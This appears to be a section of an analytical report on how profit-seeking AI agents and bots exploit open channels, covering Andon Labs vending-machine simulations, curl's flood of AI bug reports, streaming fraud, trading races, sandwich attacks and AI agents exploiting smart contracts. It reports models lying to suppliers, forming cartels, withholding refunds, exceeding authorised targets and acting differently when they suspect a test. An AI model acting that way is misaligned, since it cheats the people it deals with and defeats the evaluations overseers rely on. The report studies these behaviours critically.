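GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had never paid for. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of concealing duplicate shipments. None of the three colluded.

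The table shows the average solo balance for each model, with the conduct reported from solo and Arena games together.

| Model | Solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Cartels, invented quotes, ignored refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Cartels, lies about refunds |
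| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, no collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Cartels, lies about refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, refused cartels |

The table shows that not all AI agents cheat to make money. GPT-6 Astra had the same goal as the others and earned the most, and Andon Labs could not find any lies it had told. But most of the models cheated somebody without being told to.

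Very little of the cheating was perverse in the sense defined earlier. When Opus 5.5 uses a false quote to get a lower price from a supplier, the supplier loses as much on each can as Opus saves. A withheld refund likewise moves money from the customer to the machine. The cartels come closer to being perverse, because some customers who would have paid the old price go without a drink. The simulations therefore show agents willing to cheat for profit, but it is an inference that agents would also take up a large perverse niche. The inference seems reasonable, since an agent that will cheat the person it is writing to has no obvious reason to spare a stranger it never hears from, but nobody appears to have tested it in this setting.

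### Objections to the evidence

Andon Labs told the models to care only about money, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they did. That instruction can't be the whole explanation, because models with very similar instructions behaved so differently. The results still bear on the premise, which is about agents told to earn money. The instruction does limit what the results can show about real businesses, where a principal can also tell the agent to obey the law and pay the refunds it owes. Testing the same model with and without that addition would be useful and cheap.

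A more serious objection is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Bankrupting friends at a board game doesn't show how a person would treat them in business. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, has replied that people can generally tell a game from real life, and that nobody has yet shown that current models reliably can. This matters because an agent that mistook a real shop for a test would behave there as it did in tests. His reply is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the models would do the same in a real business.

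Knowing about the test can also make a model behave better, or just more timidly. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation works out what customers will buy. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and ranked twelfth. Opus 4.8's worries about getting reported were partly guesses about what the simulation would punish. So the simulation probably distorts the results in both directions, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

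Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. TechFeed presents the Arena results as a direct challenge to that claim, but the claim and the results could both be true. A low rate can still produce a lot of deception over a long task. If a model deceived somebody in one message out of every thousand, most short tests would find nothing, but the model would have only about a 5% chance of getting through a 3,000-message year without deceiving anyone. Opportunity matters too, because few short tests include a rival to collude with. By Andon Labs' account, Opus 5 didn't answer customers but never lied to them directly.

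Andon Labs has warned against reading too much into one evaluation, and each comparison is based on a handful of runs. Striking results also bring the company a lot of attention, though it has also published flattering results about GPT-5.5 and Astra.

### The real machines

Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of real shops, where the early problems were nearly the opposite. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Like the agents in the simulation, it was told to generate profits. According to a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs post (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*), the first agent gave stock away, turned down good deals and imagined that it had a body. Futurism reports that a later machine at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a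 PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

So telling a model only to make money doesn't always make it dishonest. Some models were so compliant that their customers exploited them. But the models in these early trials were much weaker than the ones that later formed cartels. Dishonesty may have come with greater ability, since a model that can't keep track of its own prices can't invent a convincing false one.

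The stakes were also tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines with more than 500 users and a little over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 each. The report treats scamming customers as a risk to watch for. By the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, technews reports, but a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs handed to agents in April 2026 were still losing money that September, with high costs for rent and human staff.

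We can't tell from this record whether a capable agent would cheat real people. It covers few machines, mostly run by older models, and customers in an office can complain to a human in person. Better evidence may come from Pion, a service that Andon Labs opened to a waiting list in September 2026. It lets outsiders hand a business to an agent with its own email, telephone and bank account. Andon Labs accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring must be in place first.

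### When "amoral" would be a fair description

AI agents may differ in whether they are amoral, though people often treat amorality as a fact about software in general. In the entry condition, an agent is amoral if its *m* is zero, so that it uses a niche whenever *pG* is greater than *c* + *qF*. Researchers can test a particular agent by keeping the payoff the same, changing only the chance of punishment, and seeing whether the agent starts to cheat once it has reason to believe that nobody will find out.

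Opus 4.8 might well fail this test, judging by its stated reasons, although a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced its actions. Fable 5 lied and colluded, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, whereas an agent with no scruples would have taken the money. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect each offence rather than how much harm it does.

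Training could plausibly produce that pattern. If the people or programs grading a model's behaviour penalise outright fraud but miss a slightly false quote in a negotiation, reinforcement learning will discourage the fraud and may reward the false quote. The resulting agent would have real scruples, with gaps where its graders missed bad behaviour. Developers can evidently change where those gaps are. Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game and Opus 5.5 in none. OpenAI reports a similar change in *GPT-6 Astra*. On a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, so this result deserves some caution.

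An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions. An agent with moderate scruples may behave like an amoral one if its prompt mentions only profit, particularly if it takes this as a sign that its principal doesn't mind how the money is made. Since the principal writes the prompt, the amorality may then be more the principal's than the agent's.

Selection by profit could produce amoral conduct even if no developer or principal wants it. Opus 4.6 saved "hundreds of dollars" by avoiding refunds. If the figure was $400, that is about 5% of its final balance. Suppose two versions of one model differ only in whether they pay refunds, and the one that doesn't earns 5% more. At first it runs one machine in a hundred. If the owners reassign the machines every week in proportion to the previous week's earnings, without reading any emails, it will be running 57 in a hundred after 100 weeks.

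The most profitable model on the leaderboard is an honest one, so the leaderboard doesn't show selection favouring dishonesty. But the models there differ far more in ability than in honesty, so a competent honest agent easily earns more than an incompetent dishonest one. Among agents of similar ability, selection would favour dishonesty, provided the dishonest agents keep the extra money. In the simulation they do, because the management never acts on a complaint. Real customers can dispute a charge with their bank or use another machine, and if enough of them do, the version that refuses refunds earns less and selection removes it.

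## Small gains repeated at very large scale

A gain as small as one withheld refund is worth having if an agent can collect it a million times. Much of the opportunity comes from *open channels*, which are services that accept submissions from anyone at little or no charge, such as a complaints office or a bug-reporting scheme.

An open channel works because using it takes effort. Suppose a software company pays $500 for each report of a genuine security flaw. A report takes three hours to research and write, which costs a reporter $90 if she values her time at $30 an hour. By the entry condition, she will write it only if she thinks it has at least an 18% chance of being right, so the company never sees the weaker reports. If an agent can write a report for $0.50, it can expect to profit from any report with more than a 0.1% chance of being right.

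### What a flood of reports costs

Suppose the company receives 100 reports a month, 20 of them valid, and each takes an hour to check. It therefore takes five hours of checking to find each valid report. Agents then add 900 reports, 5 of them valid. The company now has to check 1,000 reports to find 25 valid ones, or 40 hours per valid report. The senders spend $450 and collect $2,500 in rewards, a profit of $2,050. The reviewers work 900 more hours, which costs $54,000 at $60 an hour.

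The $2,500 only moves from the company to the senders, so it cancels out. That leaves $54,450 spent on finding five more flaws, so the flood is worthwhile only if finding them is worth more than $10,890 each on average. It might be, since a serious flaw in widely used software can cost its users millions. But the value of finding a flaw depends on how much later it would otherwise have been found. If somebody else would have reported it next month, the flood only got it reported a month earlier.

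All this assumes the company can find another 900 hours. If it has only 100 and can't tell good reports from bad without checking them, it will check one in ten and find about 2.5 valid reports a month instead of 20. The more a flaw is worth, the more harm the flood then does. A human reporter's average reward for $90 worth of work falls from $100 to $10, so she stops. The agents' senders lose money too, but only about $0.22 a report, so they may carry on longer. The flood is then destabilising as well as perverse, because the scheme loses the people who made it useful.

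### curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, with many billions of installations. The project, led by Daniel Stenberg, began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. CNews' *Разработчик суперпопулярной утилиты для Linux перестал выплачивать деньги* (2026) gives its record up to early 2024. Of 415 reports, 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs, and the other 66% were useless. The project had paid out a little over $70,000, or about $1,100 per vulnerability.

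Language models then made it easy to write a report that only looked convincing. Stenberg dissects one in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report described a faulty function that didn't exist and included an invented record of a crash. A model can produce such a report in seconds, as Hackaday's *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) points out, while a developer needs much longer to recognise that it's false.

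Stenberg tried milder remedies first. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned accounts, but people could open new ones. He also ridiculed some offenders in public, and one complained that this had ruined their professional life, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). In January 2026 seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, bringing the total for the year to 20. Some identified real bugs, but none a vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

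Reports started arriving again anyway, and their quality had improved. By October, Stenberg's slides describe little nonsense but many duplicates, because several people run the same tools. Many other reports describe real bugs that don't affect security. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, he wrote that about ten reports a day had been arriving and that the project had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to handle.

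So money can't have been the only attraction. Finding a flaw in famous software presumably also brings some credit, and a little credit is enough reason to write a report when doing so takes almost no effort.

The project couldn't ignore minor flaws. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that if curl declines to list a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, someone else will. From 26 October the project therefore required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Over 90% of recent submissions were in those categories. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The project also limited each contributor to two open proposals for changing the code, which slows careful contributors as well as careless ones.

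There were also real benefits. The blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites a report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted submissions that had led to corrections. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), he describes a scan that curl had asked Anthropic to run. It produced 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, 44 of low severity and one of medium, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The findings included ways to reproduce them and often suggested fixes, which ought to save the project some work.

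Stenberg complains that many AI-discovered flaws depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, so fixing them protects no one. He also expects that other people would have found the 45 if Anthropic hadn't. In the worked example's terms, many of the extra finds are worth far less than $10,890, and a few serious ones might be worth far more. Nobody has published a figure for what the finds in curl are worth. The senders don't pay for the maintainers' time, so they have little reason to check which kind they are sending.

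### Would a deposit have helped?

Some Hackaday readers suggested charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the report was good. Another reader objected that a small fee wouldn't deter anyone when the rewards are so high, and that a large one would keep out people who find a bug by accident.

In the worked example, the agents' reports earn an average of $2.28 each after costs, and over 99% of them fail. A $2.30 deposit, forfeited when a report fails, would wipe out that profit. A human reporter who is right 20% of the time would forfeit an average of $1.84 per report and still make a profit.

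The objection is much stronger when the agents are more accurate. Suppose 5% of their reports are valid. Each report earns $24.50 after costs, and it takes a deposit of about $26 to stop them. The human reporter makes only $10 a report after counting her time, so she drops out once the deposit passes $12.50. She is four times as accurate as the agents, but she leaves first because a deposit screens out whoever makes the smallest profit per report, and the three hours she spends on each one reduce hers.

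A deposit also gives the company a reason to reject valid reports, since the company decides who gets the money back. And a deposit would do little about curl's current problem, because refunding it for accurate reports doesn't limit how many of them people send.

### Songs that nobody listens to

Music streaming services accept songs from almost anyone and typically pay musicians out of a shared pool. Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play 250 million songs, so each play earns $0.004. A fraudster's bots then add 2.5 million plays. He collects about $9,900, and everybody else's income falls by about 1%. A musician with 100,000 plays loses about $4, which is too little for her to investigate or probably even notice.

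Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a scheme of this kind from 2017 to 2024. Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots* quotes his estimate from October 2017 of 661,440 plays a day, worth $1,207,128 a year at half a cent per play. He owned too few songs for this, because the services look for sudden jumps in a song's plays. That many plays would come to about 6,600 a day for each song if spread over 100 songs, but only about three if spread over 200,000.

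From about 2018, the head of an AI music company helped Smith create hundreds of thousands of songs with AI, at times thousands a week. Smith still needed people for other parts of the scheme, including helpers in several countries who registered accounts under false names, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). In April 2023, his bots played his songs about 81 million times on YouTube Music's family plans, compared with 9.3 million plays there for Taylor Swift's whole catalogue.

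Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. In October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to give up almost $8.1 million. Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* reports that the defence called the harm to each artist negligible. That may well be true, but the small harm to each artist is also a large part of why the scheme could run for seven years.

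Giving up the money only puts Smith back where he started. If repayment were the only penalty, a fraudster with a one-in-five chance of getting caught would still keep four-fifths of his takings on average, so deterrence has to come mostly from the prison sentence.

MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about* reports that Smith told the court he had devised a "perverse business model". It was only mildly perverse by the test used here, because most of the $8 million was a transfer from other musicians. The net loss was what he spent running the scheme and what the services spent looking for people like him.

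Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed counts of machine-made music. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated songs a day in early 2025 and nearly 75,000 by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*. The company's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) put the figure at nearly 90,000 by October, more than half of all uploads on the busiest days. Deezer detected over 42 million such songs between January 2025 and August 2026. The law firm Venable (2026) cites another service that removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months.

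Hardly anyone listens to these songs. They account for 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue. Fraudulent plays of AI songs therefore make up at most about 2.6% of all plays (85% of 3%), or about a third of the fraud. Most fake plays on Deezer evidently go to other music, so a service that banned AI songs completely would still have most of its fraud.

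Deezer doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fake, and it leaves AI songs out of its recommendations. In July 2026 it said it would also delete AI songs that fraudsters had used or that nobody had played for six months. This is hard on honest people who make music with AI, because a song that Deezer never recommends is more likely to go six months without a play. Deezer's chief executive nonetheless told Reuters that genuine plays of AI songs should earn money, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*.

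Musicians who don't use AI also run some risk of having their songs flagged as AI-made. Deezer claims that its detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made songs. If people upload as many human-made songs as AI-made ones, that could still mean nine wrongly flagged songs a day, or over 3,000 a year. Deezer sells the detector, so an independent test would be welcome.

By contrast, Bandcamp bans AI music, and Apple Music relies on labels and distributors to declare it. Voluntary declarations seem likely to fail, as they did at curl, because the people causing the trouble don't want to identify themselves.

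### Tickets and appointments

Bots can also take everything a channel supplies. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, for evading Ticketmaster's limits on how many tickets one customer can buy. The commission alleged that the firm used thousands of accounts to buy about 380,000 tickets in a little over a year. The firm paid nearly $57 million and resold some of the tickets for about $64 million, a margin of around $18 per ticket bought.

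Reselling tickets isn't always harmful. Like the grain trade, it can move goods to people who value them more. But performers often set low prices on purpose, and resale turns the discount they meant for their fans into income for brokers. The clearest losses are the seats that stay empty because a broker asked too much, and the money brokers spend competing to buy tickets first.

Empty places matter more when the scarce item is a public service. Britain's National Audit Office reported in December 2025 that resellers were charging learner drivers up to £500 for a driving test that officially costs £62. Learners were waiting 22 weeks on average. Suppose a reseller books ten tests for £620, sells seven at £200 each and leaves the other three unused. He makes £780, while three examiners have nobody to test and the queue gets longer.

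The government has tried making late cancellations forfeit the fee and restricting who can book. In April 2025 it increased the notice that learners must give to cancel a test without losing their fee from three working days to ten. This makes holding spare tests riskier for resellers, but a learner who cancels a week beforehand because she isn't ready also loses £62. In November 2025 it announced that only learners would be able to book, which would also stop honest driving instructors from booking for their pupils.

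Ordinary scripts are enough for most of this, and neither case depended on AI agents. Agents could extend it to bookings that people make by telephone or email, such as restaurant tables or specialist appointments, where a script can't hold the conversation.

### Claims that people used to give up on

Sometimes a flood of claims comes mostly from people asking for what they are owed. The courier firm described earlier pays $2 on average for each claim about a late parcel. If only 2% of its customers claim, a late parcel costs the firm $0.04 on average, so it won't spend $1 to deliver on time. This arrangement looks stable only because the other customers give up. If agents claim for everybody, a late parcel costs the firm $2, and spending the $1 makes sense. If a late parcel costs the customer $4, the firm and the customer are together $3 better off each time a parcel arrives on time instead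 of late.

Something similar happened to DoorDash, an American food-delivery company whose contracts made couriers settle disputes one at a time before a private arbitrator, with the company paying most of the fees. This suited DoorDash while few couriers filed claims. Then a law firm filed thousands at once, arguing that the couriers were employees. DoorDash refused to pay the fees, which came to about $9.5 million for 5,010 couriers at $1,900 a case. In February 2020 a federal judge, William Alsup, ordered it to arbitrate those cases and remarked on the hypocrisy of a company resisting the procedure it had imposed. The law firm did this without AI, using organisation and standard forms, but an agent could do the same work for much smaller claims.

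Automated appeals against parking tickets are an early example on that smaller scale. Joshua Browder's chatbot DoNotPay had overturned 160,000 of 250,000 tickets in London and New York by 2016, according to figures he gave the press. If those figures are right, 64% of the appeals were good, compared with well under 1% of the agents' reports in the worked example. The company's claims need some caution, because in 2024 it agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of overstating what its "robot lawyer" could do.

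The number of submissions is therefore a poor guide to whether a flood is harmful. The share that are valid and the work needed to check each one matter more. If a channel rejects most of a flood after careful review, it probably has a spam problem, but if it upholds most of the submissions, it has been underpaying people.

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and their banks, has tried to design a fee that accounts for this difference. Since April 2025 it has charged law firms and claims companies £250 for each case after the first ten in a year, but only £75 if the customer wins. Customers who complain without a representative pay nothing. Suppose a claims company keeps £300 of the compensation when it wins. It gains £225 from a successful case and loses £250 on an unsuccessful one, so it will only take cases with more than about a 53% chance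 of winning. The fee will stop most hopeless claims, but a customer with a reasonable 40% chance would also lose her representative.

She can still complain by herself, and an AI agent could write the complaint for her at almost no cost. Agents could do the same for everyone with a hopeless claim. The ombudsman charges its fee to the companies that used to make mass claims possible, and the fee doesn't apply when each customer's own agent files in the customer's name.

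## Profiting from speed and from the order of transactions

In 2015, trading firms raced one another more than 50,000 times a day for shares in Britain's hundred largest listed companies, and the average race was worth about £2. The firms used fast programs that had little in common with AI agents. Racing was so widespread that researchers could measure how much money it cost everyone else.

### Trading on a stale price

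*Latency arbitrage* means trading on a price that others have not yet had time to update. Suppose a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at posted prices, is offering 1,000 shares at £10.02. Prices jump in a related market in Chicago, and the shares are now worth £10.05 each. The market maker tries to withdraw its offer before other firms can buy the shares. If another firm buys them all first, that firm makes £30 and the market maker loses £30.

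Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the design of the exchanges. Exchanges accept orders at any instant and process them one at a time. Even if six firms with identical equipment see the news simultaneously, the exchange has to put one of their messages first. If the market maker is one of the six, she loses the race five times in six, which costs her £25 on average. She recovers the money by slightly widening the gap between her buying and selling prices, so her ordinary customers pay for it.

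Each firm can improve its odds by becoming slightly faster than the rest, who then have to catch up. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges. Competition doesn't shrink the £30 profit as it normally would, because the amount depends only on how far the news moved the price. The New York Fed slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe the profits as roughly constant however fast the race became.

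The £30 is a transfer, so by this report's test the loss comes mainly from what firms spend on speed. If six firms compete for £60 million a year and each spends £9 million, together they keep £6 million. Everyone else loses £60 million, which leaves a net loss of £54 million.

### What the race costs

Ordinary market data leave out failed messages, so they show who won a race but not that anyone else was in it. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also used the failed messages, which Britain's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange using its legal powers. The data covered 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The paper's main definition of a race required at least two participants trying to trade or cancel at the same price at almost the same time, with some succeeding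 and some failing.

Shares in the hundred largest companies each averaged 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner's typical lead was five to ten millionths of a second. About 22% of trading volume took place in races, and six firms won 82% of them. About a fifth of the trades had lost money one second later.

Profits from races came to 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside them, or about £5 on every £100,000. Investors were paying just over three basis points to trade, so Aquilina and colleagues calculated that eliminating the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. They estimated the total profits from races at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages had to be to count as a race.

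The British measurements are strong evidence that the races exist and cost investors money. The global figure is much less certain, because it assumes that stock markets elsewhere behave like one exchange did over nine weeks, and it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. The $5 billion is also an estimate of the money firms race to win, not of the waste. The waste is the part of that money they spend on speed, which the study didn't measure, plus any worthwhile trades that the wider price gap discourages.

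A language model responds far too slowly to compete in these races, but agents could start slower races in markets where updating a price means reading the news. When a famous singer dies, her old records become more valuable, and a shop that hasn't repriced them is in the same position as the market maker. Collectors already look for such records by hand. If a thousand agents read the obituary within seconds, the shop would sell all of them at the old price, and it would have to buy a faster agent of its own or charge a little more for records all year.

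### Choosing the order of transactions

On a blockchain, a public ledger shared between many computers, a transaction's place in the order can matter more than how quickly it was sent. Transactions on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, usually wait in a public queue until somebody assembles them into a block, which happens about every 12 seconds. Whoever assembles the block chooses the order and can favour those who pay for a good position.

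The profit available from adding, omitting or reordering transactions is called *maximal extractable value*. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) introduced the idea and described bots outbidding one another for position in the transaction order. Traders can make these profits without breaking any of the blockchain's own rules (Algithami, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, 2026).

The simplest example is the *sandwich*, in which a trader buys just before a user and sells just after. Many blockchain exchanges hold a pool of two currencies instead of having market makers post prices. People swap one currency for the other, and the exchange keeps the product of the two amounts fixed. Suppose a pool charges no fees and holds 100 A and 100 B, so the product is 10,000. If a user puts in 10 A, the pool has 110 A and must hold 10,000 ÷ 110 = 90.91 B, so she receives 9.09 B.

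If a trader sees her order in the queue and places one on each side of it, this happens instead:

| Step | Pool afterwards | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Trader puts in 10 A | 110 A, 90.91 B | Trader gets 9.09 B |
| User puts in 10 A | 120 A, 83.33 B | User gets 7.58 B |
| Trader puts in 9.09 B | 108.20 A, 92.42 B | Trader gets 11.80 A |

The trader starts with 10 A and finishes with 11.80 A, a gain of 1.80 A. The user receives 1.52 B less than she would have otherwise. If A and B are worth the same elsewhere, her loss accounts for most of the trader's gain, and the remaining 0.29 comes from the pool. As in the stale share price example, the trader's gain is a transfer from others, with some added costs.

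Users can limit the damage by stating the least they will accept. If this user insists on at least 9 B, the trader can put in only about 0.53 A ahead of her, and his gain falls from 1.80 A to 0.11 A. Fees could easily exceed that. But a strict limit makes her order fail whenever the price moves against her for ordinary reasons, so users who badly want to trade tend to set looser limits.

The analytics firm EigenPhi counted over 95,000 sandwich attacks on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025, according to TodayOnChain. They cost traders about $60 million a year, or roughly $630 per attack. Monthly losses fell from nearly $10 million to about $2.5 million over the period, although trading on these exchanges grew. One bot carried out about 70% of the attacks.

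These totals may be unreliable. A public dashboard attributed a loss of $1.79 million to a single trade. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, which develops software for ordering Ethereum transactions, argues that this figure bore no relation to what the user actually lost. Flashbots has an interest in making the problem look smaller, but one error of that size would noticeably distort a $60 million total.

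The attackers kept only about 5% of the money because they had to pay most of it to the people assembling the blocks. Paying for a place in a queue transfers money to somebody else, while building a microwave tower, as in the London race, uses up steel and engineers' time. The payments are therefore arguably less wasteful, although the user loses the same amount either way.

*Flash Boys 2.0* also warned that these profits could destabilise the blockchain. If an old block contains a large enough profit, somebody may earn more by rewriting it than by adding the next one. A ledger that people keep rewriting is useless for recording payments. Ethereum has since required the people who confirm blocks to put up deposits they can lose for cheating, which makes rewriting much more expensive.

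### Which of these trades correct prices

Traders defend arbitrage by saying that it corrects prices, and some of it does. Suppose the pool still holds 100 of each currency, but one A is now worth 1.21 B elsewhere. An arbitrageur puts in 10 B and takes out 9.09 A, which is worth 11 B elsewhere. She gains 1 B at the expense of the pool's owners, and the pool's price moves to 1.21 B, so the next user gets a fair rate. Plisio's *What Is MEV in Crypto?* cites an EigenPhi figure of about $3.37 million for arbitrage profits on Ethereum in 30 days of September 2025, though this guide from a payments company is not a strong source.

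Correcting a price is more useful the longer it would otherwise have stayed wrong. If nobody else would have noticed the error for an hour, everyone who uses the price during that hour benefits. Hardly anybody benefits when another firm would have made the same trade ten microseconds later, yet the winner earns just as much. In the London races, the market maker was often trying to correct the price too.

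A sandwich is even harder to justify as a way of correcting prices. The trader's first trade moves the price against the user, the second moves it most of the way back, and neither adds information about what the currencies are worth. Nearly 40% of the sandwiches EigenPhi counted were in pools whose two currencies barely move against each other, where there is little mispricing to correct.

### Batch auctions

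Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fill them all at a single price. A market maker who is ten microseconds slower than her rivals would then be too late only if news arrived in the last ten microseconds of the interval. That would happen about one time in 10,000, too rarely to justify building a microwave tower to trade faster.

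Even if she misses the deadline, she loses much less. Suppose she has offered 1,000 shares at £10.02, they are now worth £10.05, and three rivals each want all of them. The rivals can no longer win by arriving first, so they have to bid against one another, which raises the price she receives to nearly £10.05.

The case for trying batching seems strong, because a person saving for retirement loses nothing by waiting a tenth of a second. But the 17% saving was calculated from trading in a continuous market, and a trial could turn out differently. If only one exchange switched, firms could still race on all the others. Budish, Cramton and Shim also wrote to the US futures regulator that batching would make very short crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer near the current price. That is plausible, but the London data don't test it.

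Exchanges may also have little reason to switch. According to a summary by the investment firm a16z crypto, Budish explained in a talk that modern stock exchanges make their money by selling data and speed rather than from trading fees. An exchange that ended the race would lose some of that income.

Trading at intervals prevents the sandwich only if all the trades in a batch get the same price. Ethereum already gathers transactions into batches, called blocks, but it carries out the trades in each block one after another, which makes the sandwich possible. If everyone in a block traded at one price, the trader in the example would buy and sell at the same rate and gain nothing. The person assembling the block could still profit by leaving out somebody's order.

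### Paying an agent to look for flaws

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. If the program has a mistake, anyone who notices it may be able to take the money. Finding such mistakes is hard because it takes skill and patience to read thousands of programs, most of which contain nothing worth stealing.

In a 2025 project for Anthropic and the research programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could exploit smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and gave each agent up to an hour per contract, using simulated copies rather than a live blockchain. Between them, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million.

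Some of those attacks might have appeared in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at attacks from after that data ended. On these, the best three models succeeded in 19 cases, or 56%, and took up to $4.6 million in simulated money. Xiao and colleagues report that takings on recent contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. But two contracts accounted for 92% of the value, so that trend depends heavily on when a model first successfully attacked those two.

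The most useful result for the entry condition comes from contracts with no known flaws. In October 2025 the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently published contracts. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. Its takings averaged $1.30 per contract, which left a profit of eight cents per contract before the cost of paying anyone to set it up.

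In real use this would have been strongly perverse. The victims would have lost $3,694 and the thief would have gained only $218, because the search would have cost nearly as much as the thief took.

The eight-cent margin is already out of date. The researchers found that the amount of text a model had to process for each successful attack fell by about two-thirds in less than six months. If that alone cut the cost per contract to $0.41, the margin would rise to $0.89. More capable models would also find flaws that these missed. But several thieves scanning the same contracts would have to share the takings, because only one of them can empty each contract.

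Defenders can spend far less than attackers. A thief using GPT-5 spent about $1,738 to find each vulnerable contract, while a developer could have checked their own for about $1.22. But it is hard to find a developer who will do it. The researchers got no reply from the developers of one of the two flawed contracts and found no way to contact the developer of the other. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money in the first. A real attacker exploited the flaw in the second to take about $1,000, four days after the agent found it.

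The researchers told the agents to find and exploit flaws, so the study measures what the agents can do. It doesn't show whether an agent told only to make money would choose to exploit flaws.

### Whether exploiting code is fraud

The law on taking money through a flaw in a program is not fully settled. In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million in 12 seconds from traders who ran sandwich bots on Ethereum. According to the law firm Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), they offered trades as bait and used a software flaw to see transactions that were supposed to be private. They then substituted different transactions, leaving the bots' owners with the losses.

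Prosecutors called the scheme a bait-and-switch and charged the brothers with wire fraud, which requires a false statement or something equivalent to one. The defence replied that the brothers had outplayed other aggressive traders in a market where everybody expected such tactics. The jury couldn't agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* quotes a juror who said they had struggled to find the right legal standard.

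On 16 November 2026 the judge acquitted both brothers. She found that the bait trades were not a promise to the bots' owners, and that frustrating the "spirit" of a system is not in itself fraud. She contrasted the case with *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders he intends to cancel. Spoofing can be fraud on a regulated market because the rules there forbid it, so placing an order implies that the trader intends to carry it out. Ethereum had no comparable terms of use. She relied partly on a 2025 decision in which another judge set aside the fraud conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who took more than $100 million from a crypto exchange by manipulating prices.

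The ruling is narrower than the slogan in the headline of Protos' *Code is Law*. The judge said she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke some other law, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Steptoe suggests that binding terms of use might have brought the case closer to spoofing. Exchanges may therefore gain some legal protection by writing down what their users must not do.

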